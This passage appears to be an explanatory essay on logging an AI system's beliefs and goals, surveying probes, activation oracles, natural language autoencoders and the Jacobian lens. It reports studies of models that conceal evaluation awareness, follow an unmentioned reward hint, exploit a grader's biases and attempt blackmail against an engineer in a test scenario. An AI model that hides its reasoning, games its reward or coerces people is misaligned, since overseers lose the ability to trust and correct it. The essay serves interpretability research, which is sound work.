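| Judgment, 80% confident | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
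| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

A complete log might never end, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on. Chalmers suggested logging only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes, or only those that match a query. In a neural network, active judgments would be in the activations, while standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

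He also described two extensions. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and mechanism logging would show which internal processes were responsible. A refused applicant would probably care most about reason logging. If the log recorded that she had missed a repayment and that she rented her home, she would need the links to know which of these had counted against her.

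### From Karl to computers

Philosophers worked on a similar problem long before neural networks were common. Davidson's interpreter has only a stranger's behaviour to go on, but the interpreter David Lewis imagined in 1974 knows every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system. Lewis's version of the problem of radical interpretation is to work out from those facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. In the format Lewis suggested, each answer would state that Karl believes or desires something, to what degree and at what time, and would give the content as a sentence in Karl's language or ours.

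Lewis didn't mean this as a practical task, because nobody knows enough about Karl's brain. Chalmers replaced the physical facts with computational ones, such as a network's structure, weights, activations and training history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, but they lack a complete theory of which attitudes correspond to which facts. Theories based on information seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while theories based on use often allow several interpretations.

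Chalmers holds that a log can describe a system's states in sentences even if the system has no language of thought and contains no sentences itself. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. Their content can be a map instead of a sentence, and they don't require a mind, so engineers can log a system's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. Researchers might eventually replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories.

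The thermostat is another case of content without a sentence-like state, which counts against the second step of the argument from missing symbols. Reason logging requires more than content, though. A log can record that one belief led to a refusal and another played no part only if the two beliefs have separate effects, and Ramsey and colleagues argued that in some networks they don't. A log could accurately list everything such a network believed, and there would still be no answer to which belief led to the refusal.

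### Binding names to countries

An ordinary probe can read a proposition from a network's activations, such as that a certain square in Othello is empty, but researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues built propositional probes, which assemble propositions from parts. Chalmers describes a version for texts about where people live:

1. A name probe detects the names in the text.
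2. A country probe detects the countries.
3. A binding probe works out which name goes with which country.
4. The system writes a proposition for each pair, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The third step relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Jacob Steinhardt that when a model links two things, their activations share values in a "binding subspace", a set of directions. Suppose a text states that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in France, and that the binding subspace has two dimensions. For a name and a country, we multiply their values in each dimension and add the products.

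| | Italy (0.8, 0.2) | France (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Greg (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Ana (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The highest scores pair Greg with Italy and Ana with France. If Greg and Ana swapped countries, the first two probes would find the same four concepts, and only the binding values would change. Propositional probes therefore solve a simple version of the problem with "kill humans".

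These probes are still far from a thought log. Researchers have to choose the kinds of names, places and relations in advance, and they need training texts for which they know the true propositions. Chalmers also saw no obvious way to extend probes to goals, since researchers have no independent information about a model's goals to train them on. Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey later found that a model can encode the same fact about a person in different formats, depending on whether the text is discussing that person now or did so earlier, and that it can use only the "now" format to answer explicit questions. A probe trained on one format might therefore miss facts encoded in the other.

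### Asking one model about another

Language models can do the translating themselves. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, building on a method that Pan and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They wanted a general tool that would work on tasks very different from its training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) explains how such an oracle works:

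1. The target model reads a text, and researchers save some of its activations.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle, containing the number of the layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question.
3. They rescale the saved activations and add them to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
4. The oracle answers the question in words.

The oracle is a copy of the same chat model with a small set of extra weights. Training adjusts those weights on about a million examples, including questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of the words around a saved activation. Researchers can mark the answers because they know what text the activations came from.

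An oracle can answer fluently even when it is wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' test scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. They trained these oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

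The oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then asking again with the options reversed. Averaging the two results offsets a tendency to favour the option mentioned last. But the oracle might still pick whichever option suits the topic, without reading any belief from the activations.

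Extra training doesn't necessarily make an oracle better at reading the models it is trained on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that had learned to use a secret word in a guessing game without revealing it. Further training on activations from such models could leave an oracle unable to read particular concepts.

### Into words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed another method that doesn't require a question. Their natural language autoencoder has a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from that text alone. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with English prose in the middle instead of a list of dictionary entries. If h is the original activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training tries to reduce this loss:

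loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

The researchers score reconstruction as 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the variance of the activations. Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Initial training on summaries of ordinary texts brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that help the reconstructor, raising the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

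This training doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for accurate descriptions. The two parts could develop a private code in which a paragraph about gardening meant that the user was a lawyer. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in what the words mean.

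Many claims in the descriptions are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rate of false claims about the text as "substantial", and it stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

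Anyone can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself. One way to test its claims about what the model is thinking is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after hinting in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the description at the end of the hint, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model give odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't specify a number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. In another experiment, editing a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked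 only about half the time.

They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, more than 5% of conversations had at least one description that mentioned a test. In seven of those ten sets, the model's own output never mentioned one. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real use either reduced the mentions in the descriptions or left them unchanged. Friedman and Duede distinguish beliefs from acceptances partly by whether they respond to evidence, so this result somewhat supports calling the state a belief. But the method also missed suspicions. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, its output mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did.

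It is also hard to tell where the verbalizer's claims come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their method on a model that had secretly learned to exploit the biases of the system that graded it. AI investigators using the autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing the model's training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases. Its descriptions are good evidence of what the model had learned, but weaker evidence that the model was thinking about the biases at the moment being described.

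### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method that doesn't need a second model. They looked for directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models that make a particular word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and calculate how a small change in its activations would affect the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones.
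2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J.
3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J, then use the model's own output weights, W, to give every token a score.

In symbols, with "norm" for the model's usual rescaling and "softmax" for turning scores into probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Averaging across texts excludes directions that raise a word's score only in particular contexts. Suppose a small step along one direction changes the score for "spider" by 4, 5 and 6 in three texts, while a small step along another changes it by 9, −6 and −3. The averages are 5 and 0, so only the first counts as a direction for "spider".

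The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts. The researchers also replaced "France" with "China" inside the model for prompts about the capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed all three answers correctly. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength.

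Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the lens directions mattered more than the rest of the activations. They found each concept's pattern without using the lens and split it into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. In one experiment, the model had to name something it had chosen, such as a sport. In the other, it had to answer a two-step question like the one about the spider.

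| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest words | New answer to the two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The lens part of the concept's pattern | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, the lens part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's pattern, yet it had most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder mainly affects these answers by changing the lens part in later layers. The researchers call the activations that a few lens directions can reproduce the J-space, and compare it to a workspace that many of the model's processes can use. (The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also concludes that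 the results don't settle this.)

Most of the activity is outside the workspace. About 25 lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest at each position, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge grammar, recognise the tone of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. On two-step questions, the strongest version of the suppression reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, as we would expect if written text can replace some of its inner working memory.

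Another experiment shows that the same fact can matter both inside and outside the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently used different information to continue the text than to report the language.

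A log based on the workspace could omit part of what produced a decision. Gurnee and colleagues warn that behaviour a model has practised enough may bypass the workspace. If a lender's model had learned to mark down applicants from certain postcodes automatically, the lens might show nothing about postcodes when the model refused an applicant.

Like the list containing "kill" and "humans", the lens's output doesn't show how the words fit together. When the researchers told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, "bridge" appeared anyway. In the blackmail scenario, the words included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The words could have been part of a plan, a fear or a recognition of what the scenario was about. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar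 words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. These words influenced what the model did, but the list doesn't show which attitudes they expressed.

### Whether there is a correct log to find

Some objections to thought logging are about whether researchers can write an accurate log, and others are about whether there is a single set of attitudes to record.

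One practical difficulty is that content may depend on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. A person there could have the same inner states as someone here but mean something different by "water". The repayment that a clerk put on the wrong applicant's file raises the same problem. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or logging only the content that depends on inner states. For example, the interpreter could write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This objection concerns the method, since it shows only that the interpreter may need more than the weights and activations.

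Some contents may not be expressible in any sentence of our language. Chalmers would allow new notation for these, or a mathematical description, which we already have for the points in a triangle that represent probabilities. The natural language autoencoders give a rough idea of how much English leaves out, since scores of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that 20 to 40% of the variance is missing. Some of that gap may be due to imperfect training or the 500-token limit on descriptions, so it doesn't measure how much words could never express. Here too, difficulty in recording a state doesn't imply that the state has no content.

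The same log entry can also be true of networks that work differently. Suppose that a log contains the entry "she has missed a repayment or has no steady job". One network might have a unit for each condition and send a warning if either is active. Another might have a single unit that adds the two together and sends a warning when the total is at least 1. The first network can still react to an unsteady job if its repayment unit is removed, but the second can't react to either problem without its single unit. The entry is true of both networks but omits this difference, which mechanism logging would record for an engineer. Chalmers accepts that explaining the algorithm often gives better predictions, but defends explanations in terms of attitudes because they can supply reasons and are easier for people to follow.

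*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises a more fundamental objection. It applies a problem from Quine and Davidson, that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence equally well. If so, there might be no unique list of attitudes to recover, and a thought log would partly reflect the interpreter's choices.

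Two different interpretations of a loan system can predict exactly the same decisions. Suppose the system refuses a loan when the odds of default multiplied by the cost of a default are greater than 1, with the cost measured as a multiple of the profit on a good loan. On one interpretation, the system sets the cost of a default at four times that profit. On the other, it sets the cost at only twice the profit but always estimates the odds of default to be twice as high as on the first interpretation.

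| Applicant | Chance of default if the cost is 4 | Chance of default if the cost is 2 | Odds × cost on either interpretation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 17% | 0.4 | approve |
| Second | 17% | 29% | 0.8 | approve |
| Third | 33% | 50% | 2 | refuse |

The two interpretations give the same decision for every possible applicant, so testing more applicants wouldn't help. If the system is a language model, the lender could prompt it for a probability. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities fit their decisions well, but using a stated probability to choose between the interpretations assumes that it reflects the model's actual estimate. The lender could also look for an inner state that tracks the risk. If one in three past applicants who produced the same state as the third applicant had defaulted, a theory that explains content by information would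 favour 33%.

That evidence helps only if the lender has a reason to use it to choose between the interpretations. According to the abstract, we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave one interpretation. If two interpretations still meet every justified constraint, better probes or oracles could not show which is correct, because there would be no further fact to discover.

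Davidson thought this was no worse than being able to give a temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. On that view, a log should record only what all the acceptable interpretations have in common. For the third applicant, it could record that the expected loss was twice the expected profit, but not whether the system thought she was likely to default or was just very averse to losses. She might be able to correct a mistaken estimate of her risk by supplying better information, but she would have to take up an aversion to losses with the lender.
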